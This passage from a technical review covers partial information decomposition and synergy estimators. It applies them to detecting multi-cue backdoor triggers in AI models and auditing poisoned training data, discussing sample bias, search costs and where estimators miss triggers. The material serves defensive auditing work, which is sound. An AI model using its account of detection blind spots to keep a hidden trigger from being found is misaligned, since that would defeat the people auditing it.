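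3. Adding a source can't increase redundancy, so the three cues together have none. This makes the parts in the first two rows of the lattice table zero.
4. Cues 2 and 3 together determine cue 1. The identity property, applied to cue 1 and this pair, gives 1 bit of redundancy, so {1}{23} is 1 bit. By symmetry, so are {2}{13} and {3}{12}.
5. These three parts add up to 3 bits, but the record contains only 2. The part {12}{13}{23}, which lies above them, must therefore be −1 bit or less, which contradicts the assumption that no part is negative.

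*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter proof with weaker assumptions. The cues each provide 1 bit about a 2-bit record, so if no part is negative, some of their information must overlap. At least one pair must then have redundancy, which steps 1 and 2 rule out. This proof needs the identity property only for independent single cues, and it doesn't need the rule that adding a source can't increase redundancy. It does assume that relabelling makes no difference, which the 2014 proof also used but didn't state. The conflict also holds for any larger number of sources, but not for two, where BROJA has all three properties.

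Matthias and colleagues also strengthened the earlier result about the chain rule. If the order of the target's features makes no difference, the chain rule is incompatible with two modest requirements: a source with no information about the target has no redundancy with any other source, and two sources that each determine the target are fully redundant. This conflict arises even with two sources, and allowing negative parts doesn't resolve it. Finn and Lizier's measure keeps the chain rule by giving up the first requirement. If a behaviour copies cue 1 and cue 2 is irrelevant, their measure gives the two cues 1 bit of redundancy, so a tester could mistake an irrelevant word for a second copy of the trigger.

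Another solution is to let the decomposition depend on the order of the target's features. Matthias and colleagues constructed such a decomposition, which keeps the chain rule, the identity property and nonnegative parts. In the earlier example, where the target records the first coin and then whether the two coins match, their decomposition gives each coin 1 bit of unique information. If the target records the same two facts in the opposite order, the result is 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy instead.

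### Do the parts have to add up?

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, attribute the XOR conflict to the rule that the parts must add up to the total. When the target is a record of the three sources, {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} are always equal in size, and the paper proposes leaving one of them out of the sum. The XOR example then gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 bits, the correct total.

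The correction doesn't extend to other targets. Their counterexample has three separate XOR triples, or nine bits in all. Each source holds one bit from every triple, and the target copies one bit from each triple, each from a different source. The parts are the same as before, with 1 bit each in {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12}, but the target now contains 3 bits. A rule that always adds up the same parts must give both systems the same total, so it is wrong for at least one. The proof assumes Williams and Beer's axioms for redundancy and the identity property for independent sources.

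Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, reach a broader conclusion without assuming any axioms. They consider only systems made of pieces that each group of sources either determines completely or has no information about, and they measure each part by the entropy of the pieces that match its label. In the nine-bit example, they link the triples so that the third bit of the target is the XOR of the other two. The parts stay the same, but the total falls from 3 bits to 2. So no formula can calculate the total from parts of this kind. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a decomposition also needs to describe the relations between parts.

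Matthias and colleagues defend the adding-up rule. They argue that information from cue 1 is either also available from cue 2 or not, so the redundant and unique parts must together account for all of it. If they don't, at least one part isn't what its name suggests.

The 2026 result also depends on counting each recorded bit in full, even when the other two determine it. MMI doesn't count bits this way. It gives the XOR example 1 bit in {1}{2}{3} and 1 bit in {12}{13}{23}, for a total of 2. For the unlinked nine-bit system it gives 1 bit and 2 bits, for a total of 3. The drawback is that MMI lacks the identity property.

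| Requirement dropped | Who drops it | What a tester loses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent cues have no redundancy about a record of both | MMI, Williams and Beer | Separate effects can look redundant or synergistic |
| No part is negative | Ince | Parts are no longer amounts, and can cancel out |
| Relabelling the target changes nothing | The order-dependent construction | Listing "rude, wrong" instead of "wrong, rude" can change the result |
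| The target chain rule holds | BROJA, MMI | Results for separate features of a response can't simply be added |
| The parts add up to the total | Kolchinsky, Lyu and colleagues | A part is no longer a percentage of the joint information |

All these counterexamples use a target that records several things at once. A tester who randomises the cues independently and scores a single behaviour as yes or no avoids them. Matthias and colleagues note that a measure could still have all the desired properties within a restricted class of cases. But the 18 parts can be hard to use even where no contradiction has been proved. Even in the simple three-cue AND, the equations did not determine the size of the three-way part.

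### Merging cues into two groups

A tester can avoid the full lattice by treating several cues as a single source. Rauh and colleagues point out that two-source measures still work if we divide the variables into groups. For example, cues 2 and 3 can become one source with four values, which the tester compares with cue 1.

For the three-cue AND, cue 1 provides 0.138 bits, cues 2 and 3 together provide 0.294 bits, and all three provide 0.544 bits. The synergy between cue 1 and the pair is therefore between 0.112 and 0.25 bits. For three-cue parity, this synergy is 1 bit, although a randomised test of any two cues detects no effect.

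A tester can use merging to identify the cues responsible by comparing each cue with all the others as a group. Suppose the trigger is an AND of cues 1 and 2, and cue 3 is irrelevant. The synergy is between 0.189 and 0.5 bits when cue 1 or cue 2 is alone, and zero when cue 3 is alone. A single split is much less informative because, if cues 1 and 2 are in the same group, their joint effect counts as unique information from that group and the synergy is zero.

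This is an example of a general problem that Chicharro and Panzeri (2016) identified in *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain*. In Williams and Beer's framework, redundant parts stay the same across different decompositions, but unique and synergistic parts can change. Unique information from a merged group therefore doesn't show that any single cue in it is responsible.

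Van Santen and colleagues show that their bounds for two sources hold for every pair of merged groups. However, the lowest synergy allowed for one split may be incompatible with the lowest for another. For 21% to 100% of random distributions with three or four sources, depending on the type, no nonnegative decomposition reached the minimum for all pairs at once. A tester should therefore report a range for each split rather than combine the minimums into one decomposition.

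### O-information

O-information gives a single number for the balance of redundancy and synergy among any number of variables. For N variables, counting the behaviour as one of them, it is

Ω = (N − 2) H(all variables) + Σ [ H(one variable) − H(all the others) ]

where the sum runs over the variables. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does. With two cues and a behaviour, it equals the co-information.

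O-information improves on the older interaction information when there are three or more cues. Williams and Beer found that interaction information is +1 bit both for three-cue parity and for three cues that are all copies of the behaviour, so it can't distinguish pure synergy from pure redundancy. O-information can, because it is −2 bits for parity and +2 bits for the copies.

O-information doesn't show which cues form the trigger or how many it needs. It is −0.206 bits for a three-cue AND and −0.189 bits for a two-cue AND with an irrelevant third cue. It also treats the behaviour like any other variable, so three cues that always appear together in records of ordinary use make it positive even if they have no effect on the model.

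### The backbone decomposition

Rosas and colleagues designed the backbone decomposition to show what size of combination matters. It extends their disclosure-based definition of synergy from single cues to groups. For each group size m, it finds the most information about the behaviour that someone could disclose without revealing anything about any group of m cues. This maximum can be calculated by linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

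For the three-cue AND, the values are:

- With no restriction, someone can disclose all 0.544 bits.
- Without revealing any single cue, they can disclose 0.294 bits by stating only whether all three cues match. The activation rate is 50% if they match and zero if they don't.
- Without revealing any pair of cues, they can disclose 0.138 bits by stating only whether the number of cues present is odd.

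The differences between successive levels divide the total into parts of 0.25, 0.156 and 0.138 bits. For a two-cue AND with an irrelevant third cue, the parts are 0.5, 0.311 and 0 bits, so the last part distinguishes the two triggers. With five cues, there are five parts instead of 7,579.

As in the two-cue version, purely additive effects don't count as synergy, so all of their information is in the first part. But the backbone pools all groups of the same size, so it can show that some three-cue combination matters, but not which one.

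### Shannon invariants

Shannon invariants, a 2025 proposal, summarise the lattice with averages that don't depend on the redundancy measure. They build on a count that Matthias and colleagues also use, the degree of redundancy, which is the number of single cues that can each supply a part. Adding up the information from each cue counts every part that many times. Dividing this sum by the joint information therefore gives the average degree of redundancy:

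Average redundancy = Σ I(Xᵢ; Y) / I(all cues; Y)

A companion measure, the average degree of vulnerability, counts how many cues the tester can't lose without losing the information. Its numerator adds up the information lost when the tester hides each cue in turn:

Average vulnerability = Σ I(Xᵢ; Y | all other cues) / I(all cues; Y)

The table compares these averages with the other two summaries.

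| Pattern with three cues | O-information, in bits | Backbone parts, in bits | Average redundancy | Average vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every cue copies the behaviour | +2 | 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Parity | −2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Three-cue AND | −0.206 | 0.25, 0.156, 0.138 | 0.76 | 1.38 |
| Two-cue AND and an irrelevant cue | −0.189 | 0.5, 0.311, 0 | 0.77 | 1.23 |

The averages separate copies from parity but barely separate the two kinds of AND. They can show that some information needs a combination of cues, but not which combination. In the three-cue AND, the information from each cue alone adds up to 0.414 bits, so at least 0.130 of the total 0.544 bits must come from combinations, as long as no part is negative.

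The individual terms in the vulnerability sum are more useful for identifying which cues matter. In the last row of the table, hiding either cue 1 or cue 2 loses 0.5 bits, and hiding cue 3 loses nothing. In the three-cue AND, hiding any one cue loses 0.25 bits. If the cues are randomised independently, a loss above zero means the cue changes the activation rate in at least one setting of the others. The loss doesn't show which cues work together, because a cue that triggers the behaviour alone also causes a loss. The tester can find this out by measuring the activation rate for every combination of the few cues with a loss above zero.

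## Estimating synergy from limited samples and high-dimensional inputs

The examples so far mostly treated activation rates as exact. But a tester measures them on a limited number of prompts, and chance differences between cells can look like synergy. Suppose two words have no effect on a behaviour that occurs on half of all prompts. With 25 prompts in each cell, the measured rates might be 44% with neither word, 52% and 60% with each word alone, and 48% with both. A plug-in estimate, which uses measured rates as if they were the true ones, gives 0.007 bits of guaranteed synergy.

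### The bias for two cues

Plug-in estimates of entropy are too low on average. The standard first-order correction, which *Measurement Entropy and Conditional Information in Time-Reversed Young Interferometry* gives for photon counts, adds (K − 1)/(2N) nats, or about 0.72 × (K − 1)/N bits, where K is the number of different outcomes that occur and N is the number of observations.

Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y). The joint table has the most cells, so H(X, Y) has the largest shortfall. The formula subtracts it, so the mutual information comes out too high:

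Bias of I(X; Y) ≈ 0.72 × (cells in the joint table − values of X − values of Y + 1) / N bits

| Quantity | Count | Bias, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Information from one cue | 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 | 0.72/N |
| Information from both cues | 8 − 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 | 2.16/N |
| Guaranteed synergy | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 | 0.72/N |

Guaranteed synergy is the joint information minus the sum of the information each cue carries alone. Under MMI, two irrelevant cues have an estimated synergy of about 1/N bits on average.

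At 100 prompts with equally likely cells, the bias is 0.007 bits, which is small compared with the 0.189 bits of guaranteed synergy in a perfect AND. The bias is a bigger problem when cues are rare. In the earlier example, where each cue appears in 1% of prompts, a perfect AND has only 0.00014 bits of guaranteed synergy. Even with 10,000 prompts, the bias is 0.00007 bits, half the true value.

The table assumes that both outcomes can occur in every cell. In a perfect AND, only one outcome can occur in each cell, so only four of the eight entries in the joint table can be nonzero. The same arithmetic gives −1 for the pair and 0 for each cue, so the estimate is too low by 0.72/N bits. In the rare-cue example, the estimate for a real trigger would average about 0.00007 bits over many tests of 10,000 prompts. The average would be about the same for an irrelevant pair if the behaviour were common.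 Both figures are rough because, on average, only one prompt in 10,000 contains both cues.

### Shuffling and bias corrections

Shuffling the outcomes among the prompts works better here than a fixed threshold in bits, because each shuffle keeps the same cues and the same number of activations. Suppose only one of the 10,000 prompts contains both cues, and it is the only one that activates. A shuffle returns the activation to that prompt in about 1 of every 10,000 shuffles, so chance is an unlikely explanation even though the score is tiny. If the cells share a set of base prompts, the tester should shuffle outcomes only among versions of the same base prompt, because differences between base prompts would otherwise add noise.

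A shuffle test shows whether a score is higher than chance would explain, but the score may still be biased. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, studied the size of this bias in simulations and brain recordings. If each source has R possible values, the target has S, and there are N samples, the bias of synergy grows in proportion to S × R²/N, and that of redundancy at most in proportion to S × R/N. In the decompositions they tested, synergy depends on the full table of both sources and the target, whereas redundancy needs only the smaller tables with one source each. A small sample therefore exaggerates synergy much more than redundancy.

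They tested three corrections:

- Quadratic extrapolation recalculates the parts on halves and quarters of the data, fits a curve in 1/N, and reads off the value for an infinite sample.
- Shuffle subtraction calculates the parts on shuffled data, where the true values are zero, and subtracts the average from the original estimate.
- The merged correction combines the other two, with weights chosen to minimise the error on simulated data.

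Extrapolation usually overestimated synergy slightly and shuffle subtraction underestimated it slightly, so the merged correction was the most accurate. All three worked well when N was above 4 × S × R². This threshold is 32 prompts for two yes-or-no cues and a yes-or-no behaviour, and 800 if each source has 10 values, such as 10 ranges of prompt length and 10 topics. These figures assume that prompts are spread reasonably evenly across cells. Extrapolation in particular requires many observations in every cell, so it can't give a reliable estimate when only one prompt contains both cues.

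Correcting for bias can reverse a conclusion. Lorenz and colleagues analysed 6,209 pairs of neurons in the auditory cortex of mice, with about 140 trials per session. Synergy was larger than redundancy in the plug-in estimate, but smaller than redundancy after each of the three corrections. Across this and two other recordings, the bias was about 60%, 200% and 800% of the corrected synergy. In another dataset, they measured brain activity before a picture appeared, when it couldn't contain information about the picture. The plug-in estimate still showed synergy among three brain areas, and the corrections removed it. A tester can run a similar check by replacing the cues with coin tosses.

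### The cost of searching all pairs

A list of 1,000 candidate cues gives 499,500 pairs. Each pair needs four cells, but pairs can share the no-cue and single-cue cells. That leaves 1 + 1,000 + 499,500 = 500,501 different cells. At 25 prompts per cell, the search takes about 12.5 million prompts.

With this many tests, some irrelevant pairs will score highly by chance. If each irrelevant pair has a 5% chance of passing the threshold, about 25,000 of them will pass. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%, the tester can divide 5% by the number of pairs (the Bonferroni correction), so that each irrelevant pair has about a one in ten million chance of passing.

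For irrelevant cues in equal-sized cells, the guaranteed synergy multiplied by 1.386N roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. This gives a threshold of about 2.8/N bits for a single pair and 20.5/N bits for the full search. The next table shows how many prompts it takes for a trigger's true synergy to reach the threshold, at which point the odds of detection are roughly even.

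| Pattern | Guaranteed synergy, in bits | Prompts per pair in the full search | Prompts for the whole search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect AND | 0.189 | About 110 | About 14 million |
| AND that works half the time | 0.018 | About 1,160 | About 145 million |

The stricter threshold requires about seven times as many prompts per pair, but testing every pair multiplies the number of cells by more than 100,000. Most of the model runs therefore come from the number of pairs rather than from allowing for chance. Triggers with three cues are much harder to search for, because 1,000 candidates form 166,167,000 triples.

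Shuffle tests need an adjustment too. Estimating a probability of one in ten million directly takes at least ten million shuffles per pair. A faster method is to shuffle the outcomes once for all pairs, record the highest score among them, and repeat this about 1,000 times. A pair's score on the unshuffled data must then exceed the highest score from at least 95% of the shuffles.

Another option is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported pairs that are false. This is more lenient than Bonferroni when many pairs have real effects. If only one pair in the list is a trigger, it has to pass almost the same threshold under either method.

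For a perfect AND, a tester can first test each pair with one prompt containing both cues, then build the full table only for pairs that activate. This takes 499,500 prompts, plus the follow-up tests. The first pass finds the trigger using the activation rate alone, and synergy only helps to classify it afterwards.

### Convex and neural estimators for text and images

A trigger may depend on features that nobody has listed, so a tester might prefer to use a whole instruction and a whole message as the two sources. But almost every text or image is unique, so a table with one row for each would have only one observation in almost every row. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, proposed two ways to estimate BROJA despite this problem.

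CVX works with discrete sources that have up to about 100 values each, so the tester first sorts texts or images into clusters, or numbers into ranges. These clusters or ranges give a table of each source against the target. CVX then runs BROJA's search over the joint distributions that match both tables. This is a convex problem, so standard solvers can reliably find the best answer. CVX outputs redundancy, the two unique parts and synergy, in bits.

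*MaxEnt3D_Pid* (Makkeh, Chicharro and colleagues, 2019) provides a program that solves four problems of this kind for three discrete sources. The program also reports how far each answer might be from the optimum, which accounts for numerical error in the solver but not sampling error in the input.

BATCH uses neural networks instead of clusters:

1. Train one classifier to predict the target from source 1 and another to predict it from source 2.
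2. Take a batch of n examples and use two further networks to build an n × n table for each target value. Each entry pairs source 1 from one example with source 2 from another.
3. Rescale the rows and columns repeatedly until the table agrees with the two classifiers.
4. Adjust the networks to maximise co-information, and repeat on new batches.
5. Calculate the four parts from the final table.

Each batch stands in for the whole dataset, so BATCH is an approximation. Its accuracy also depends on the classifiers.

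Both methods gave the exact BROJA values for AND, OR and XOR. A harder test used three hidden 50-dimensional vectors: one that affected only source 1, one that affected only source 2, and one that affected both. Fixed transformations turned these vectors into high-dimensional inputs, and the label depended on different combinations of the vectors. R, U and S are redundancy, total unique information and synergy, in bits.

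| What the label depends on | Expected | CVX | BATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared vector | R 0.58 | R 0.16, S 0.05 | R 0.29, U 0.04 |
| Source 1's own vector | U 0.56 | U 0.16, S 0.05 | U 0.30 |
| Both sources' own vectors | S 0.56 | R 0.07, U 0.01, S 0.14 | R 0.11, U 0.04, S 0.15 |
| Half of each vector | R 0.13, S 0.27 | R 0.04, U 0.01, S 0.07 | R 0.06, U 0.02, S 0.06 |

Both methods identified the dominant part but found only about a quarter of the expected synergy. CVX also found 0.05 bits where none was expected. The expected values are approximate. Liang and colleagues estimated the total information from the accuracy of the best model, then counted all of it as synergy when the label depended on both sources' own vectors. Some of it may have been available from one source alone, as it is for an AND function. But the estimators also missed about half of the total information, which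 can't be explained by how that total was divided.

They then applied the methods to eight real datasets, using CVX for the first four and BATCH for the rest. People rated from 0 to 5 how much each kind of information mattered, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to have the same total as the estimates.

| Dataset | Redundancy | Unique, total | Synergy | Synergy from people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
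| AV-MNIST (spoken and written digits) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0 |
| ENRICO (app screens) | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.34 | Not rated |
| VQA 2.0 (questions about photographs) | 0.79 | 0.87 | 4.92 | 6.58 |
| CLEVR (questions about drawn shapes) | 0.55 | 0.48 | 5.16 | 6.19 |
| MOSEI (emotion in videos) | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| UR-FUNNY (humour) | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| MUSTARD (sarcasm) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
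| MIMIC (hospital records) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.01 | Not rated |

The largest estimated part was also the largest in the ratings for four of the six datasets. For the other two, humour and sarcasm, it ranked second in the ratings, but the raters barely agreed about synergy there. Because of the rescaling, the comparison tests only the proportions, not the number of bits.

The high synergy values for questions about pictures make sense, because VQA 2.0 pairs the same question with different images that have different answers. Sampling bias could still account for part of them. At CVX's upper limit of about 100 values for each source and for the target, the rule from Lorenz and colleagues requires 4 × 100 × 100², or 4 million, examples. In a smaller sample, many combinations of clusters appear only once or twice, so they seem to determine the answer. The same bias could affect a case study of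 teenagers' moods, which found 0.40 bits of synergy between typed words and typing speed from 844 samples.

For a backdoor test, the target should be the model's behaviour, not the correct label. Liang and colleagues used predictions as the target for ten types of model that combine two inputs. On average, the predictions had 0.41 bits of redundancy, 0.37 of unique information and 0.21 of synergy. When an input had almost no unique information, synergy had a correlation of 0.73 with the drop in performance when that input was missing. This is good evidence that the estimates reflect a real dependence on both inputs, even if the number of bits is wrong.

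### Gaussian estimators

If the sources and target are jointly Gaussian, the covariance matrix determines every information quantity. Covariance measures how two variables vary together. For one source and one target with correlation ρ, the formula is

I(X; Y) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

For larger systems, information can be estimated from the determinants of covariance matrices, which takes far less data than estimating a probability table. Lorenz and colleagues found that their corrections worked well when the number of samples was more than 12 times the number of dimensions in each variable, so variables with 20 dimensions need about 240 samples. An older correction by Venkatesh and colleagues scales all parts of the decomposition down by the same proportion, although synergy is more biased than redundancy. In the simulations, it left errors as large as 30–40% of the joint information.

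*Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) settled an open question about Gaussian BROJA by proving that when each source is jointly Gaussian with the target, the search can be limited to Gaussian distributions without missing the optimum. Its algorithm, Thin-PID, treats the two sources as noisy copies of the target and searches for the correlation between the two noises that minimizes the joint information. *Redundancy and Synergy in Multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell Order* (Kolchinsky, 2026) gives a direct formula for this minimum with two sources, so no search is needed. For more sources, Kolchinsky's method handles up to a thousand and guarantees an answer within 0.01 nats of the optimum.

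*Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, May 2026) gives formulas that also show how many sources have to act together. For each group size, the method keeps each group's relationship with the target but makes the groups independent of one another given the target. Synergy at size three is the information gained by moving from pairs to triples in this altered system.

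One test of the formulas used five sources. Two of them contained a signal hidden by noise that cancelled out when they were added, and the other three hid a second signal in the same way. With 1,000 samples, the average estimates were within 0.0022 nats of the true values. The pair that hid the first signal had 3.14 nats of synergy, more than ten times as much as any other pair, and the triple that hid the second signal also stood out. Computing total synergy took under a second for 300 sources, but computing the full breakdown by size exceeded a limit of 1,000 seconds at 15 sources. The terms aren't simple amounts, because they can be negative. One term in the five-source test was −0.90 nats.

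A fast method that picks out the right pair sounds ideal for finding triggers, but XOR shows the problem. With fair, independent cues, both cue 1 and the behaviour are present in a quarter of prompts, so their covariance is

0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0

Each cue has zero covariance with the behaviour and with the other cue. A Gaussian estimator therefore treats all three variables as independent, and its information estimates converge to zero as the sample grows, although the true synergy is 1 bit.

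With AND, each cue has a squared correlation of 1/3 with the behaviour, and the Gaussian formulas happen to give the correct synergy under MMI, 0.5 bits. But covariances reflect only the best additive prediction. For an AND that works half the time, each squared correlation is 1/7. The correlations are the same for an additive pattern in which the behaviour activates about 12% of the time with neither cue, 50% with one and 88% with both. The Gaussian formulas give 0.13 bits of synergy for both patterns, so they can't distinguish a combined trigger from two separate effects.

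A tester could add the product of each pair of cues as another source, which would make XOR and AND detectable. With 1,000 cues, this would add 499,500 sources, so the tester would again have to search every pair.

Lorenz and colleagues found similar problems in real data, where the Gaussian method gave extremely low information values for two of their three recordings of individual neurons. In simulations with discrete variables, it sometimes gave synergy or redundancy where there clearly should have been none. They recommend the discrete method for such data, and yes-or-no cues in prompts are also discrete.

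### Continuous data that isn't Gaussian

Zhao and colleagues extend Gaussian estimation to other continuous data with Flow-PID. It trains three normalizing flows (neural networks that transform data reversibly), one for each source and one for the target, to make each source jointly Gaussian with the target. Thin-PID then calculates the parts of the decomposition. Reversible transformations preserve mutual information, so in principle the flows lose none. Zhao and colleagues report more accurate and efficient estimates than earlier methods on synthetic data.

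The flows don't solve the XOR problem, though. Transforming each variable separately can't make independent variables depend on each other, so every covariance stays at zero whatever the flows learn. If the joint information is computed from those covariances, it is zero too. The theorem that the transformation preserves information also assumes continuous variables, so it doesn't cover a behaviour scored yes or no.

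*Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues, 2024) avoids the Gaussian assumption by using nearest neighbours. The standard nearest-neighbour method for mutual information finds the distance from each data point to its k-th nearest neighbour across all the variables together, then counts the points within that distance for each variable separately. When the variables are strongly dependent, the separate counts include few extra points. To estimate redundancy, the paper counts points that are close in either source, not only those close in both.

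The method assumes that the density of points hardly changes between neighbours. That assumption is reasonable for continuous measurements, but prompts with the same yes-or-no cues are all zero distance apart. Ehrlich and colleagues note that gates such as AND have no standard continuous version.

This estimator is based on a continuous version of the measure from Makkeh and colleagues, which allows negative components. The definition gives awkward results even when the probabilities are known exactly. When the target is the sum of two independent sources plus a little noise, 6.50 of the 7.14 bits of information are synergy. When the target copies source 1 and source 2 is irrelevant, the synergy is still 5.53 bits, offset by −5.53 bits of unique information from source 2. A tester using this measure would therefore get high synergy for a single-cue trigger paired with almost any other cue.

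### How much information a sample can certify

Some quantities cannot be estimated without making assumptions about the data. Suppose a tester collects N prompt-response pairs and never sees the same prompt or response twice. The pairs might come from a continuous process with unlimited mutual information, or from a fixed list of N² equally likely pairs. In the second case the mutual information is 2 log₂ N bits, and the sample still has about a 61% chance of having no repeats.

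The two samples look the same, so no method can reliably certify more than about 2 log₂ N bits of information from N samples. This is about 20 bits for 1,000 samples and 40 bits for a million, so each extra bit requires about 41% more data. The limit matters when the target is a whole response or its embedding (a list of numbers that represents it), because the joint information may then be very large. A yes-or-no behaviour has at most 1 bit of entropy, so the limit doesn't affect it.

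Neural estimators can also be far off when the true value is small. *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) compares eight of them on discrete data with a true mutual information of 0.5. The paper's own method gave 0.478 and MINDE gave 0.254, while the other six gave between 1.10 and 1.60. Synergy is a difference between quantities like these, so an error as large as those six made in estimating the joint information could easily exceed the synergy of a perfect AND.

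### Cues lost before the calculation

Clusters and embeddings create a different problem, because they can discard a cue before any information is measured. If a tester clusters messages by topic, adding "frankly" to a hotel complaint probably leaves it in the same cluster. Messages with and without the word then have the same distribution over clusters. The clusters therefore carry no information about the cue, and the measured synergy is zero even if the model's behaviour depends entirely on that word.

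Partial loss also has a large effect. The table shows a perfect AND with equal cells, where the tester records cue 1 correctly but infers cue 2 from a cluster that is sometimes wrong.

| How often the cluster is wrong about cue 2 | Guaranteed synergy | Synergy under MMI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.189 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.094 | 0.266 |
| 25% | 0.032 | 0.094 |
| 40% | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 50% (unrelated to the cue) | 0 | 0 |

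An error rate of 10% removes about half of the synergy, and collecting more prompts doesn't bring it back.

Changing how the inputs are represented can alter the parts of the decomposition even when no information is lost. Liang and colleagues described points in two overlapping clouds by horizontal and vertical position, and then by angle and distance from the centre. The total information was the same, but the redundancy they found using positions disappeared when they used angle and distance. Two testers could therefore disagree about synergy just because they used different embeddings.

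Choosing the embedding to fit the target reduces the loss. In *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings*, Hourican, Dignum and colleagues (2026) compared 13 ways to compress questionnaire answers into a few categories, then measured the synergy between one answer and this summary of the rest. The best method kept as much information about the target as possible. When it compressed four or more answers, its synergy values correlated at 0.92 with those from the uncompressed data. Despite this high correlation, the values could all be too low by a similar proportion.

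In the depression questionnaires, synergy was 6% to 9% of the information, and redundancy was much larger. In an empathy questionnaire, synergy dominated for 45% of the pairs. The researchers attribute this difference to questionnaire design, since the depression questionnaires measure a single kind of severity and the empathy questionnaire measures four aspects of empathy. But small samples inflate synergy, and the empathy sample had only 1,973 people, compared with 154,291 in the larger depression sample.

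Their data preparation also shows how rare cues can be lost before the analysis begins. They excluded the question about suicidal thoughts because so few people reported any, and merged the two most severe answers to each of the other questions. Merging had little effect on synergy, which stayed at about 19% of the target's entropy with two, three or four answer levels. The excluded question is closer to a rare trigger word, and the analysis cannot measure its synergy with the other answers once it has been removed.

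An embedding trained to predict the behaviour from one source alone can also lose the cues. If the behaviour is the XOR of two cues, neither cue predicts it alone, so nothing in the training objective favours keeping either. If it is the AND of the cues, each cue is predictive alone, but only when the training data includes prompts that contain both, and ordinary records may not include any.

When the suspected cue is known, a tester can check for this directly by adding the cue to a few hundred prompts and seeing how often the cluster changes, or whether a simple classifier can detect the cue from the embedding. If the classifier can't, a synergy of zero doesn't show whether the cue helps trigger the behaviour.

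## Synergy between images, text and other modalities

When a model takes both images and text, the whole image is one source and the whole text is the other, so nobody has to list candidate cues before measuring synergy. This helped make multimodal learning, which trains models on several kinds of input (modalities), the main machine-learning use of partial information decomposition. The decomposition also informs design decisions, because a model can manage without one of two redundant modalities, but if the two are synergistic, training a separate model on each won't be enough.

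*Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 170 studies that apply information theory to multimodal learning. They point to the lack of a standard evaluation, along with the familiar problems of handling high-dimensional inputs and more than two sources.

### The correct label and the model's answer

The target in these studies is sometimes the correct label, which makes the synergy a property of the data, and sometimes the model's own output, which makes it a property of the model.

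Suppose a task asks whether a caption matches a picture, and neither the caption nor the picture alone gives any hint. The correct label then has 1 bit of synergy. A model that ignores its input and always answers "yes" has no synergy, because its output never varies. If a tester uses the benchmark's labels as the target, this model and a perfect one get the same synergy score.

A backdoor reverses this difference. A patch in the picture and a word in the question are unrelated to the correct answer, so they have no synergy about it, but they may have a lot about the model's output. In poisoned training data, however, the cues do have synergy about the label, because the attacker has changed the labels of examples that contain both. The label is therefore a sensible target for auditing a training set, while the output is the right target for auditing a model.

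### Synergy when the labels are incomplete

*Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multi-Modal Data* (Liang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) uses the correct label as the target. It considers a researcher who has labelled images, labelled texts and unlabelled image–text pairs, but no labelled pairs. Under BROJA, redundancy and unique information depend only on the two source–target tables, so the labelled images and labelled texts are enough to calculate them. Calculating synergy also requires the joint information, which depends on how the label varies with both modalities at once.

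XOR shows why the missing data matters. If two independent features each appear in half of the examples and the label is their XOR, then for any two of the three variables, all four combinations of values are equally common. The same is true if the label is decided by a fair coin toss. The synergy is 1 bit in the first case and zero in the second, but no amount of data on pairs of variables can distinguish the two cases.

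Synergy is easier to estimate for a clean combined trigger. If the behaviour never occurs without cue 1 and never occurs without cue 2, every activation must come from an input with both. The unlabelled pairs show how many such inputs there are, which is enough to calculate their activation rate and then the synergy. This works only if the behaviour was recorded while both modalities were present, because running the model on images alone would produce no activations.

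Liang and colleagues derive two lower bounds on synergy. The first starts from redundancy:

Synergy ≥ Redundancy − I(X₁; X₂) + min I(X₁; X₂ | Y)

The minimum is taken over every joint distribution that fits the three datasets. For a perfect AND with equal cells, only one distribution fits, and the bound equals the exact BROJA value of 0.5 bits. The paper also reports that the bound is exact for XOR, at 1 bit. But the coin-toss label fits the same data as XOR and makes the last term zero, so the formula gives a bound of zero.

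The other lower bound uses how often the best image-only and text-only classifiers disagree. Frequent disagreement must come from unique information or synergy, so subtracting the larger of the two unique parts from a multiple of the disagreement rate leaves an amount that must be synergy. This bound is also zero for XOR, because neither modality alone carries any information about the label.

An upper bound on synergy is the largest joint information that the data allow, minus the redundant and unique parts. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known, even when the label has only four values. The method therefore drops some of the constraints and uses an approximation, which makes the bound looser.

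On 100,000 random distributions of three binary variables, the lower bounds were on average 0.18 bits below the true synergy and the upper bound was 0.62 bits above it. The next table gives results for real datasets, with the larger of the two lower bounds.

| Dataset | Lower bound | Synergy from complete data | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENRICO (app screens) | 0.01 | 1.02 | 2.09 |
| MUSTARD (sarcasm) | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
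| MOSI (sentiment in videos) | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| UR-FUNNY (humour) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
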